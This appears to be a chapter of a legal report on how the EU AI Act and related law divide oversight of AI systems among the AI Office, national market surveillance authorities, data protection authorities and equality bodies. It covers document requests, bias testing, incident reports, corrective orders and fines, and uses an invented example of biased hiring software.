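If the AI Office isn't responsible, Article 74 determines which authority is. For high-risk systems related to products in Section A of Annex I, the market surveillance authority is the one that already enforces the product's own safety law. According to *Article 74* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a state may choose a different authority "in appropriate circumstances" if it ensures coordination with the sector's regulator. Section A now contains 11 laws, covering products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Cars, aircraft and machinery are in Section B, and their regulators rely almost entirely on the sector's own law.

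Financial supervisors oversee the high-risk systems that banks, insurers and other regulated financial institutions sell or use, but only if the system is directly connected with a financial service. This includes a bank's credit-scoring system but not its hiring software, so one bank can answer to two market surveillance authorities. Here too, a state may choose another authority if it ensures coordination.

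The rule on police, migration and the courts is stricter. A state must choose either a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. The rule covers the Annex III categories for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, and justice and democratic processes, as well as biometric systems when they are used for those purposes. If police use a facial recognition system to search a crowd, a data protection authority or its equivalent is responsible. If a football club uses the same system to spot banned fans, the case goes to whichever authority the state has named for other biometric systems.

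In 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, recommended that governments choose those authorities to oversee all the police, migration and justice systems (gdpr.blog.hu, *Responsible authorities for the enforcement of the AI Act on national level*, 2024). Data protection authorities already supervise how the police handle personal data, and governments can't instruct them. But these authorities are less used to judging whether a system is accurate enough or properly documented, which is much of what the AI Act requires.

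For the remaining high-risk uses, including hiring, education and welfare benefits, the Act doesn't specify a type of authority. According to the European Commission's *Article 70*, an authority needs enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks. Every two years, the state must report to the Commission on whether its authorities have adequate money and staff.

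### What stays with the rights bodies

Rights bodies keep their own mandates even for systems that the AI Office supervises. The office's exclusive competence covers only duties under the AI Act, so a data protection authority can still investigate a chatbot under the GDPR.

A rights body listed under Article 77 can't enforce the Act, for example by fining a provider for poor documentation or ordering a recall, unless its government has separately named it as a market surveillance authority. Article 77 originally gave these bodies special access to information only about high-risk systems in Annex III, such as hiring software. The amended article has no such limit, so an equality body could also use it to get information about a medical device.

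### Three systems

The table applies these rules to hiring software that one company built on another's model, a chatbot from the company that made its underlying model, and a diagnostic device for hospitals. It assumes that all the AI Act's duties already apply, including the postponed high-risk ones.

| | Hiring software | Chatbot | Diagnostic device |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Office | Has the model's developer met its duties for the model? | Has the developer met its duties for the model and the chatbot? Do users know they are talking to a machine? | Has the developer of any general-purpose model inside the device met its duties for that model? |
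| Market surveillance authority | Did the provider test for accuracy and bias? Does the employer follow the instructions? | Do businesses outside the developer's group use the chatbot lawfully? | Is the device safe, and does it perform as claimed? |
| Notified body | No role | No role | Does the device meet its requirements before sale? |
| Data protection authority | May the employer use applicants' data in this way? Did a machine decide alone? | May the developer use people's conversations and its training data as it does? | May the hospital and the manufacturer use the patients' data? |
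| Equality body | Does the ranking put a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage? | Does a business that relies on the chatbot treat a protected group worse? | Do patients of one ethnic origin get a worse service? |
| Others | Labour inspectorate: does the employer respect employment law? | Consumer authority: does the developer mislead consumers? | Health inspectorate: does the hospital provide safe care? |

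Small changes in the facts can change which authority supervises a system. If the model's developer sold its own hiring software, the AI Office would supervise that product, while a national authority would supervise a competing one. Both authorities would apply the same requirements, but they might interpret "appropriate" accuracy differently. Employers using either product would still answer to the same national authority.

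A company can also become the developer of a model by modifying someone else's. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, this usually happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A hiring company that retrained an open model this heavily would become the provider of both the model and the system, and the AI Office would supervise it instead of its national authority. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less computing power than that.

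Marketing can also change which authority is responsible. If the chatbot's developer sold a version for diagnosing disease, that version would be a medical device, and the Annex I exception would put it under the medical devices authority. The general chatbot would stay with the AI Office, even if patients often asked it about their symptoms.

The equality body's role is the least certain entry in the chatbot column. Equality law covers employers, landlords, hospitals and other service providers. It is easy to apply when a letting agency uses the chatbot to screen tenants, but harder to apply to a stereotyped answer in a private conversation, where nobody has refused the user anything.

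### How four countries have divided the work

The next table shows four national designs on 17 June 2026, using the designations and counts of artificialintelligenceact.eu.

| Country | Market surveillance under the AI Act | Status | Bodies on the Article 77 list | Equality body on the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ireland | 15 existing bodies, with the enterprise minister as contact point | In law | 9 | Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission |
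| France | Existing sectoral authorities; the consumer and anti-fraud directorate coordinates | Proposed | 3 | Defender of Rights |
| Netherlands | Ten sectoral authorities; the data protection authority and the digital infrastructure inspectorate coordinate | Draft law of April 2026 | 6 | Netherlands Institute for Human Rights |
| Cyprus | The Commissioner of Communications alone | Designated | 7 | Ombudsman |

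Ireland closely follows the logic of Article 74. Its 15 authorities include the Central Bank, the Data Protection Commission, the medicines regulator and the Workplace Relations Commission. The Workplace Relations Commission already decided discrimination complaints from workers and job applicants, so Ireland gave a product safety function to a body that rules on equality law. The government planned to open a National AI Office by 2 August 2026 to coordinate the 15 authorities and take over as contact point. Euronews (2025) reported in September that Ireland described itself as one of the few member states fully ready to enforce the rules.

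In Cyprus, complainants can go to one authority, the Commissioner of Communications, and companies won't get different interpretations of the Act from different offices. But the Commissioner needs expertise in everything from medical software to credit scoring. Article 74 allows one authority to cover products and finance if the sector's own regulators are kept informed and involved. To oversee police and migration systems, the Commissioner would have to meet the same independence conditions as a data protection authority. Hungary's problem is more obvious because its market surveillance authority is the Minister for Enterprise Development, and a minister can't meet those conditions. Hungary therefore needs another body for police systems.

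France and the Netherlands both missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for governments to name their authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that a week before the deadline, 13 of the 27 governments had not announced any authorities and 21 had not submitted an implementing law. The choice in France reportedly took longer because authorities disputed who should get which powers. Luxembourg's parliament was still examining a bill, and an early election had slowed work in Germany.

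The delay affects complaints about businesses that use a chatbot more than complaints about the chatbot's developer. The AI Office can already investigate the developer, but a complaint about a business needs a national authority with a legal mandate. As of 17 June, neither the French nor the Dutch proposal had become law.

Denmark shows that a country can name its authorities and still have gaps in supervision. Its law of August 2025 named the Agency for Digital Government, the data protection authority and the courts' administration, so artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the matter as settled. But *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler*, published in the newspaper B.T. on 6 August 2026, reported that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor and that Danes had no way to complain. Both accounts could be accurate if the 2025 law didn't cover the transparency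 duties that had just started.

### The lists of rights bodies

All member states now have an Article 77 list of fundamental rights bodies, though two still lacked one six months after the November 2024 deadline, according to Kroet (2025), *Italy and Hungary fail to appoint fundamental rights bodies under AI Act*. Governments have very different interpretations of which bodies belong on the lists.

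All four countries in the table list equality bodies. Spain's list also includes its equal treatment authority, along with regional ombudsmen and consumer protection offices, according to *Authorities protecting fundamental rights* by AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisory agency. But the Luxembourg government's *Autorités de protection des droits fondamentaux* (2024) names only the media regulator, the data protection commission and the labour inspectorate, leaving out the country's equality body, the Centre for Equal Treatment. Hungary lists only its data protection authority.

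An equality body that isn't on the list keeps its ordinary powers, so a Luxembourg job applicant can still ask the Centre for help, but the Centre may have more trouble getting the provider's test results. A country can correct this kind of omission without new legislation. Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence*, a government page, invites organisations that think they qualify to apply for a place on the Austrian list.

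Luxembourg's data protection commission is already on the Article 77 list of rights bodies, and the government's draft law would also make it the country's main market surveillance authority. As a rights body, it could then ask for documents that it already held as a product safety regulator. That would save time, but the commission would also be reviewing the compliance of systems whose data use it might separately penalise.

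### How many authorities there are

The law firm CMS argues in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* that so many authorities will inevitably interpret the AI Act differently, at least in its first years. It takes the figure from a Commission list, which it treats as proof that all member states met their duty to notify the Commission of their authorities.

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) counted eight national contact points, out of a possible 27, on the European Commission's list in March. An April version on the Commission's website also has eight names, but marks three of them as awaiting final adoption. The Commission's list was also blank for Finland and Hungary, although both had already named their authorities.

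The figure of 2,000 seems to count all EU product regulators. CMS describes 38 product categories, including crystal glass, tobacco and tyre labels, whereas Annex I of the AI Act lists only 20 laws. Many of the 2,000 will never handle an AI Act case. If every member state named as many authorities as Ireland, the total would be 405, although regional authorities in Germany and other countries could push it higher. CMS's concern about inconsistent interpretation would still apply with about 400 authorities.

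Counts of the rights bodies are more reliable. CMS found 208, and the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis (2025) found 210 in May 2025, when two countries had yet to report. The country entries in artificialintelligenceact.eu's June 2026 table add up to 213. CMS and the June table differ only on Bulgaria, Cyprus and France. The totals are a poor measure of how well people are protected, since Spain's 20 entries include many regional offices and Latvia's single entry is its national ombudsman.

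### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a 46-country organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The treaty focuses on rights instead of products. Article 26 requires each party to set up or designate one or more independent "mechanisms" to oversee compliance, with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. If a country chooses mechanisms other than its existing human rights structures, it must promote cooperation between the two where practicable. A country may therefore give the whole task to its equality body or human rights institution.

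If a government named its equality body a market surveillance authority under the EU AI Act, that body would enforce product requirements such as risk management and documentation. Under the convention, it would supervise duties closer to its normal work, including respect for equality and the prohibition of discrimination throughout an AI system's life.

The convention is much weaker in other respects. It provides no fines and no power to withdraw a system, and it leaves the supervisor's powers to national law. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a country may apply the convention's obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures", so an equality body might have no say over a private employer's hiring software. The convention also requires EU members to apply EU rules in their dealings with each other. Signatories outside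 the EU have more freedom. The United Kingdom, for example, has no equivalent of the AI Act and could make its Equality and Human Rights Commission the supervisor.

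## How documents, test results and incident reports pass between authorities

An equality body can't tell from a rejection letter whether hiring software marks down older applicants. The evidence, if there is any, is in the provider's test reports and the employer's records. Article 77 of the AI Act gives the rights bodies on each country's list a way to obtain it. A body first asks for documents. If they don't settle the matter, it can ask the market surveillance authority to test the system, and the authority must closely involve the body in the test.

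### Asking for documents

Article 77 did not apply until 2 August 2026, so the July 2026 amendment changed this procedure before any authority could use it. The *Article 77* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows both versions.

| | Original text | Text since July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the material | Provider or deployer; the body informs the market surveillance authority | Market surveillance authority, which must obtain the material from the provider or deployer if necessary |
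| What a body can get | Documentation under the AI Act | Information or documentation under the AI Act |
| Systems covered | High-risk systems in Annex III | No limit |
| Speed | No rule | "Without undue delay" |
| Cooperation | No general duty | Both sides must cooperate and assist each other |
| Technical tests | High-risk systems only | High-risk systems only |

Both before and after the amendment, Article 77 lets a body request only what it needs for its mandate, and only within its jurisdiction. The European Commission's online edition of the Act still shows the old wording on its *Article 77* page, under a notice that the amendment has changed it.

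The original text did not name the recipient of a request. In *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias*, a handbook for Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the Oxford researcher Mittelstadt (2024) assumed that requests would go to the market surveillance authority. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) thought that a body could send its request directly to the company. Their reading is better because the original text required a body to inform the market surveillance authority of each request, which would have been pointless if the authority had already received it.

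In their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), adopted in January on the Commission's draft of the amendment, the two data protection bodies welcomed a single contact point because it would reduce the burden on companies. But they warned that a procedure running only through the market surveillance authority might be less efficient. They wanted the authority to be an administrative point of contact that passed requests on without judging whether they were necessary or proportionate. They also asked for a duty to answer without undue delay, including across borders, and for a clear statement that data protection authorities kept their existing powers.

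Lawmakers adopted the duty to answer promptly and the statement on existing powers, but they did not limit the market surveillance authority to passing on requests. The authority must grant access "subject to the conditions" of Article 77, which include necessity, and the article doesn't specify who decides whether a request meets them. An authority could therefore hold up an equality body's request that it finds too broad. This matters in Hungary, where the market surveillance authority is a minister and the only listed rights body is the data protection authority, which must be independent of government but would be asking the minister for documents.

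The amended article also has no procedure for cases in which the provider is in another country. The EDPB and EDPS had pointed to the GDPR's detailed rules on mutual assistance as a model. An equality body in Portugal that wants the file of an Irish software company has to rely on the Portuguese authority, which may need help from an Irish one.

Rights bodies don't always need this route. Recital 36 of the amendment confirms that they keep any power under other EU or national law to request information directly from a company. Data protection authorities benefit most, because the GDPR lets them obtain from an organisation all the information they need for their tasks. Anu Talus, the EDPB's chair, said in the press release on the EDPB's *114th Plenary meeting* (2026) that data protection authorities must keep a central role in the processing of personal data. Equality bodies are in a weaker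 position. Two EU directives of 2024 require governments to give them effective access to the information they need to establish discrimination, but these powers are new, as the deadline for national laws was June 2026.

The amendment makes rights bodies go through the market surveillance authority, but it also widens what they can request. "Information" is broader than "documentation" and could cover the authority's own test results or inspection notes. The amendment also removes the Annex III limit, which helps mainly with regulated products, because the Act requires hardly any documents about systems that aren't high-risk.

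### What the documents show about bias

Once the high-risk duties apply, the most useful file will usually be the provider's technical documentation. Mittelstadt advises equality bodies to begin with the performance measures, which should include accuracy for particular groups. The file also has to explain where the training data came from, how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them, and whether the system could reinforce its own bias by learning from its outputs. Even small decisions about cleaning the data can matter. For example, if older applicants more often have gaps in their records, discarding incomplete records will leave them underrepresented in the training data.

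The provider decides which groups to compare, and its choice can hide a disadvantage to some people. For example, if the provider of hiring software compares only men with women, the results may not show a disadvantage to older applicants.

| Applicants | Number | Shortlisted | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men under 50 | 700 | 210 | 30% |
| Men aged 50 or over | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| Women under 50 | 900 | 270 | 30% |
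| Women aged 50 or over | 100 | 18 | 18% |

A report by sex would give 30% for men and 28.8% for women. A report by age would give 30% for people under 50 and 27% for people 50 and over. Chance could easily explain either gap. But the gap for older women is 12 percentage points, and a gap that large would appear only about 1% of the time if the software treated everyone alike.

Mittelstadt tells equality bodies to look for disparities that affect people with a combination of characteristics, such as age and sex, because providers tend to report one characteristic at a time. But finding such a disparity may not be enough to win a case. In *Parris* (2016), the Court of Justice refused to find discrimination on a combination of two grounds where neither ground established it alone. Older women might therefore need a national law that goes further.

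A provider also chooses how to measure fairness. Overall accuracy counts wrongly rejecting a good applicant and wrongly shortlisting a poor one as the same kind of error, so two groups can both have 90% accuracy while one suffers nearly all the wrongful rejections. Mittelstadt suggests matching the measure to the harm. For cancer screening, this means comparing how often the system misses the disease in each group, and for police identification, how often it wrongly flags people. For hiring, he suggests comparing the rates of positive outcomes, since past hiring data probably reflect prejudice and nobody knows how rejected applicants would have performed.

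The accuracy that a provider promises for each group deserves equal suspicion. Mittelstadt describes a skin cancer program whose maker sets a lower expected accuracy for patients with darker skin, so the program works as documented. He argues that an equality body would do better to ask whether anyone has developed a comparably accurate system for those patients.

A file that shows no gap between groups still needs checking, because the easiest way to close a gap is to make the system worse for the group that was doing better. Mittelstadt calls this "levelling down". The retrained diagnostic program in the earlier invented example closed its gap partly by missing more cases among patients with lighter skin. A body can detect this only if it gets each group's figures from before and after the correction. Some fairness measures take an existing inequality as their baseline. If women already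 receive public housing 20% less often than men, for example, such a measure may check only that the gap doesn't grow.

The largest gap in the provider's file is what a particular employer did with the software. According to Mittelstadt, the Court of Justice prefers to compare the proportion of each group that a rule affects, so an equality body has to know who applied and whom the software ranked highly. The provider's file contains only test data. The amended Article 77 helps because the market surveillance authority can also request documents from the deployer. However, deployers must keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, so if an applicant complains a year later, the employer may have deleted them.

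Some deployers must also assess the impact on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system, and report the results to the market surveillance authority. This duty covers public bodies, companies that provide public services, and companies that check creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. It doesn't cover most private employers. The assessments are predictions, so they contain no evidence of how the system actually affected people.

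These documents will not settle whether a gap between groups is unlawful, because equality law sets no percentage threshold. Mittelstadt notes that courts have instead used phrases such as "considerably more" or "far more". He expects the AI Act's standards to explain how to measure bias but not how much of it is illegal.

### Testing the system together

If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone has infringed rights law, the rights body can send the market surveillance authority a reasoned request for a technical test. Mittelstadt suggests two good reasons for a request: the provider reported too few measures, or it defined the groups too narrowly. In the hiring example, an equality body that had only separate figures for sex and age could ask for a test that combined them.

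The market surveillance authority must then organise the test within a reasonable time and with the body's "close involvement". The Act doesn't define these terms. To be useful, the involvement would have to begin before the test, when the authority chooses the groups, the measures and the data. It should also cover the employer's settings, because hiring software may behave very differently depending on how much weight an employer gives to unbroken careers.

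Getting the data will often be the main difficulty. To test for ethnic bias, the authority needs cases in which it knows people's ethnicity. Article 4a of the AI Act allows providers and deployers to process such data to detect bias, but it doesn't mention authorities. They would need another legal basis, or they could have the provider run the test under supervision. Testing for bias by age or sex is easier, since the GDPR doesn't count either among its specially protected categories.

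Few equality bodies will be able to run such a test themselves. Mittelstadt recommends that they build some expertise or work with market surveillance authorities and outside researchers. He warns that the two most popular free toolkits for measuring bias, from IBM and Microsoft, have significant limitations. Sharing the work with a market surveillance authority makes sense because the authority can get access to the system and the equality body knows which comparisons matter in law.

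The right to request a test covers only high-risk systems. Software that recommends tenants to a private landlord is generally not on the Annex III list unless it evaluates their creditworthiness. An equality body could ask for existing documents about such software but couldn't require a test. The market surveillance authority might still agree to one, and the equality body could cite the new duty of mutual assistance in its request.

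### Incident reports and the EU database

Some information should reach rights bodies without a request. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. If the incident infringes EU law that protects fundamental rights, Article 73(7) requires the authority to inform the listed rights bodies. Mittelstadt expects this to keep equality bodies up to date on actual harm.

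A provider can recognise a death without legal advice, but to report a rights incident it has to conclude that someone broke the law. With indirect discrimination, that depends on whether the employer can justify the disadvantage, which a provider rarely knows. A provider also has little incentive to state in writing that its product led a customer to discriminate. Many reports may therefore come after a court or an equality body has already found discrimination. They would still be useful, because a provider generally has to report within 15 days of becoming aware of an incident, and its report could lead the market surveillance authority to look at other employers with the same software.

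Medical devices are a special case, because their makers already report injuries and malfunctions under medical device law. The AI Act requires them to report only infringements of rights law, which are the incidents that rights bodies should hear about.

Providers of high-risk systems under the AI Office's supervision report incidents to the Office. It must pass the information to the market surveillance authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be where the harm occurred. If a chatbot developer with a representative in Ireland reported an incident in Portugal, the Irish authority would receive the details. The Office must also apply Article 73(7) with the necessary changes, which should mean informing rights bodies, but the amendment doesn't specify which countries' bodies.

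A rights body can also search the EU database, in which providers must register most Annex III systems. Providers must register even the Annex III systems they consider harmless enough to be exempt from the high-risk rules. The Commission had proposed dropping the requirement for these exempt systems. The EDPB and EDPS objected that this would encourage unjustified exemptions, and pointed out that it would save at most 1,485 companies about €100 each. Lawmakers kept the requirement but shortened the entry, so providers no longer have to summarise why they think the system is exempt or list the countries where they sell it. A body that doubts an exemption can ask the market surveillance authority for the provider's full assessment.

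The part of the database that covers systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control is closed to the public. Only the Commission and the market surveillance authorities for those fields have access to it. If a police force develops such a system itself, the technical documentation stays on police premises, and only security-cleared staff of the market surveillance authority may see it. Article 77 contains no exception to these limits. An equality body may therefore never learn that such a system exists, although people who suspect discriminatory policing are among those most likely to seek its help.

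### Confidentiality and trade secrets

Article 78 requires rights bodies to keep what they receive under Article 77 confidential, including trade secrets and source code. This makes it harder for a company to refuse a request, since the recipient can't publish the file. But an equality body that wants to help an applicant go to court may have read a report showing that the software disadvantages her and not be allowed to give it to her.

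The Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) offers a way to handle such conflicts. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the decision. The agency relied on trade secrecy and told her little more than that it had weighted certain data about her equally. The information she did receive suggested, contrary to the assessment, that she was creditworthy.

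The Court held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. A mathematical formula alone doesn't satisfy this right because it isn't intelligible, but telling CK how different data about her would have changed the result might be enough. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much she may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a business secret, because a member state can't fix the result of this weighing in advance.

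CK was exercising an individual's right under the GDPR, so the ruling doesn't govern requests under Article 77 or give equality bodies the task of weighing secrets. Its reasoning is still useful to them because the Court relied on an earlier case that allowed a national court to inspect protected personal data before deciding whether to disclose them to the other party in full or in part. A judge in a discrimination case could treat a provider's test report in the same way. An applicant may not need the source code if she can get the shortlisting rates for each group, and a company will find it hard to argue that those rates are a valuable secret.

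Equality bodies that decide cases themselves can't fairly rule against an employer based on a report the employer hasn't seen. The AI system's provider may want to keep the report from the employer, its customer, and usually isn't a party to the case. The equality body might do better to use the confidential report to work out which figures it needs, then demand them from the employer under its own powers.

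### Documents that need not exist yet

Article 77 already applies, but most of the documents it covers come from high-risk duties that have been postponed. Until December 2027, a provider of hiring software can truthfully answer that it has no technical documentation under the AI Act. The same is true of risk management files, deployers' logs and fundamental rights impact assessments.

The delay also affects tests and incident reports. The amendment postponed both the rules that classify a system as high-risk and the duties that follow from classification. A provider could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, so the right to a test and the duty to report incidents don't apply to any system. A provider that prepared its documentation early could also argue that it did so voluntarily, whereas Article 77 requires documentation to be created "pursuant to" the Act. A rights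 body could reply that documentation written to meet the Act's requirements fits that description well enough.

The gap may be permanent for older systems, because they remain exempt until their design changes significantly. The EDPB and EDPS opposed this exemption when the Commission proposed the Act in 2021. In 2026 they warned that a later start date would let more systems qualify for it. A provider that wants to avoid the paperwork has a reason to launch before December 2027 and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

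Some material already exists. Market surveillance authorities can collect information about banned practices and transparency duties, and an equality body could ask for it, for example to learn what an authority found out about software that infers employees' emotions. A data protection authority can demand the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data, which may describe how an employer uses its hiring software. Medical device makers must keep detailed files under their sector's law. Those aren't AI Act documents, but the new duty to exchange information could help a rights body see the relevant parts.

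### Information that the AI Office collects

Suppose an equality body suspects a hiring tool of disadvantaging women, and the AI Office supervises the tool because its provider also made the underlying model. The equality body would have to persuade the Office that it is covered by Article 77, since the article refers to market surveillance authorities, which the Act defines as national authorities. The equality body has a strong argument, because the amendment gives the Office all the powers of a market surveillance authority for these systems, and recital 33 gives it the same role and responsibility.

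Article 75a(8) is a harder obstacle because it provides that information the Office collects under its supervisory powers "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation". A developer could argue that a discrimination case serves the purpose of equality law instead. Recital 32 supports this view by analogy. For very large online platforms, it allows officials to use information collected under the AI Act to enforce the Digital Services Act, or vice versa, only if the company agrees.

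The equality body could answer that Article 77 is part of the same regulation, so giving it the documents serves one of the regulation's purposes. Protecting fundamental rights is among the Act's stated aims. The amended article also requires authorities to exchange information when necessary to enforce the AI Act "and the respective other Union legislation". On a narrow reading of Article 75a(8), that duty would have no effect for the systems that reach the most people, and nothing in the recitals on Article 77 suggests that lawmakers intended this. The broad reading is more coherent, but a developer could use the word "only" to make a serious case for resisting disclosure.

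The Court of Justice considered a similar limit in a 1992 competition case about Spanish banks. It held that national authorities could not use information from the Commission's inquiries as evidence in their own proceedings, but could take it into account when deciding whether to open a case. If the Court applied the same approach here, an equality body could use the Office's information to decide where to look but would have to gather its own evidence. In January 2026, the EDPB and the Commission were preparing joint guidelines on the AI Act and the GDPR, which could clarify the position for data protection authorities.

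Access to documents about general-purpose models is also uncertain. In 2024, Mittelstadt thought it was unclear whether equality bodies could get them, because the documents go to the AI Office and national authorities on request. A market surveillance authority that can't finish investigating a high-risk system without information about the underlying model can ask the Office for it, and the Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. This procedure serves the authority's own investigation, so an equality body would have to persuade the authority to open one.

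Article 75a(8) covers only what the Office collects with its own investigative powers, so other authorities can still get information in other ways. The Office must publish its decisions on fines and non-compliance, including their main content. Data protection authorities can question the developer directly under the GDPR. An equality body can also start with the employer. Employers outside the developer's corporate group remain under national supervision, so the national market surveillance authority can obtain the instructions, the logs and any test results that the developer gave the employer, and pass them on under Article 77. The equality body would still lack the developer's internal tests, but it would have the records of how the software ranked the applicants who complained.

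## Corrective orders, fines and remedies when both regulators act

Once an authority has found a problem, its powers depend on which law it enforces. A market surveillance authority can have the product changed or taken off the market. A data protection authority or equality body mostly acts against the organisation that used the product. Someone seeking compensation for harm will usually have to go to court.

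### Orders against the product

Under Article 79 of the AI Act, a market surveillance authority with "sufficient reason" to think that an AI system presents a risk must evaluate it against all the Act's requirements. The 2019 market surveillance regulation defines a product as presenting a risk if it could damage a protected interest more than is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose or foreseeable use. For AI systems, the protected interests are health, safety and fundamental rights, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. If the authority identifies a risk to fundamental rights, it must inform the listed rights bodies and cooperate fully with them.

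If the system breaks the Act, the authority must order the provider, or another company in the supply chain, to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, or less if the product's own safety law sets a shorter limit. Three weeks is little time to retrain and retest hiring software, so a provider with a serious bias problem may have to stop selling it in the meantime. In non-urgent cases, the 2019 regulation gives the company at least 10 working days to comment before the authority decides.

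The company must correct every copy it has supplied in the EU. If it fails to act, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country and must notify the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other authorities must restrict the system too. If someone objects, the Commission has six months from the notification to decide under Article 81. For example, if Ireland notified a ban on 1 March, the other countries would have to follow from 1 June if nobody objected, or from 1 September at the latest if Portugal objected and the Commission sided with Ireland. For banned practices, the periods are 30 days to object and 60 days for the Commission to decide.

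If a provider met a harmonised standard but the standard itself was at fault, the European Commission's *Article 81* text requires the Commission to start a separate procedure, which can end the standard's presumption of conformity. One national case about biased software could therefore affect every company that relied on the same standard.

Article 80 deals with providers that wrongly treat an Annex III system as exempt from the high-risk rules. The authority can order them to comply, and they face a fine if they misclassified the system to avoid those rules. Article 83 covers formal faults, such as a missing CE marking. Medical devices and other Annex I products follow their own sector's procedures where those give equivalent protection.

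The AI Office has the same powers over the systems it supervises, and some extra ones. The European Union's July 2026 amendment lets it impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover until the company obeys. The Office can also make a company's promises binding and close the case. That may fix the product sooner, but it leaves an injured person without a finding that the company broke the law, which they could have used in court.

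### When a system complies and still presents a risk

Article 82 is the main way for a rights finding to change a product that meets every requirement of the Act. The European Commission's *Article 82* page gives the procedure:

1. The market surveillance authority evaluates a high-risk system under Article 79 and finds that it complies.
2. The authority consults the relevant rights body on its country's Article 77 list.
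3. It finds that the system nevertheless presents a risk to health or safety, to fundamental rights or to another public interest.
4. It orders the provider or another operator to remove the risk, within a period it may set. The operator must do this for every copy it has supplied in the EU.
5. The member state informs the Commission and the other governments immediately. The Commission consults the countries and companies concerned, decides whether the measure is justified and, if necessary, proposes a different one.

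In the previous section's invented example, hiring software had a shortlisting rate of 30% for most applicants but only 18% for women aged 50 or over. Suppose the provider had tested for sex and age separately, found small gaps and documented them, and the authority accepted that as compliance. An equality body with complaints from older women could bring the authority the combined figures. It couldn't force the authority to open an evaluation, but Article 79 obliges the authority to evaluate a system once it has sufficient reason, and a 12-point gap would be hard to dismiss. The authority could then order the provider to stop the software from marking down career breaks, or to block the settings that caused the gap.

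The market surveillance authority still makes the decision. It must consult the equality body but does not have to follow its advice. If the authority finds no unacceptable risk, Article 82 gives the equality body no appeal. The equality body would then have to go to court under national law or act against each employer separately.

Article 82 of the AI Act lets authorities order a company to act on an AI system that follows the rules but still presents a risk. The order is not a penalty, because the company has broken no rule, though a provider could fairly complain that it feels like one. EU product law has had a similar procedure for compliant but dangerous products since 2008, and the AI Act extends it to fundamental rights. This makes the procedure less predictable, because a company can more easily estimate how often a machine will injure someone than whether an authority will find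 a statistical gap unacceptable.

The article sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, whereas Article 81 allows six months. It doesn't mention withdrawal or recall, though "all appropriate measures" could include both. It also doesn't require other countries to act on a justified measure, so a company that ignored its EU-wide duty might face separate proceedings in each country.

The biggest limitation is that Article 82, like the right to request a technical test, covers only high-risk systems. This excludes most software for landlords, and probably also older systems with unchanged designs and any hiring software before December 2027.

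### What rights bodies can order

Data protection authorities have the strongest powers of any rights body. Under the GDPR, they can reprimand an organisation, order it to change how it uses personal data or to erase the data, and ban the processing temporarily or permanently. For an employer using hiring software, a ban on processing applicants' data has much the same effect as a recall, because the software can't rank people without their data. The ban binds only the organisation it addresses, so other employers can keep using the same software until an authority examines them too, unless the provider is itself responsible for the processing, for example because it trains its model on applicants' records.

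Equality bodies' powers vary by country. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights gives non-binding opinions. The French Defender of Rights makes recommendations and can submit its views to a court. Denmark's Board of Equal Treatment makes binding decisions and can award compensation, and Sweden's Equality Ombudsman can sue. The two EU directives of 2024 on equality bodies require each country to let its bodies submit observations to courts and to give them at least one further role in litigation, such as suing on a victim's behalf. Shrishak and Pénicaud (2025), in *European Policy Guidelines on AI and Algorithm-Driven Discrimination*, advise equality bodies to use litigation alongside complaints, inquiries and advice to governments.

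Some equality bodies can act without an identified victim. In *Feryn* (2008), the director of a Belgian company that installed garage doors had said publicly that he wouldn't hire immigrants, and the country's equality body took the company to court. The Court of Justice held that this could be direct discrimination even though no rejected applicant had come forward. National courts could publish their finding, order the employer to stop or award damages to the equality body. Similar powers would be useful against hiring software, because rejected applicants rarely know they have a case. But the employer in *Feryn* had declared his policy openly, whereas an equality body challenging software would first have to show that it disadvantaged a protected group.

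### When the authorities reach different findings

A market surveillance authority and a rights body can examine the same hiring software and disagree. The table assumes that the high-risk duties apply.

| Findings | Provider | Employer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software complies; employer's data use breaks the GDPR | May keep selling | Must obey the data protection authority's order, which may be a ban |
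| Software complies; employer's use discriminates | May keep selling, unless the authority orders a change under Article 82 | Must obey a court order or binding decision; a recommendation has no such force |
| Software breaks the AI Act; employer's use breaks no rights law | Must correct, withdraw or recall it | May lose the software although its own use broke no rights law |

The AI Act doesn't make any of these findings binding on another authority. The amended Article 77 preserves rights bodies' independence. Both sides must cooperate for "coherent application" of the law, but that duty doesn't settle whose view prevails. An authority that wants to assess GDPR compliance itself would probably have to consult the data protection authority first, under case law that the Court of Justice developed for competition authorities.

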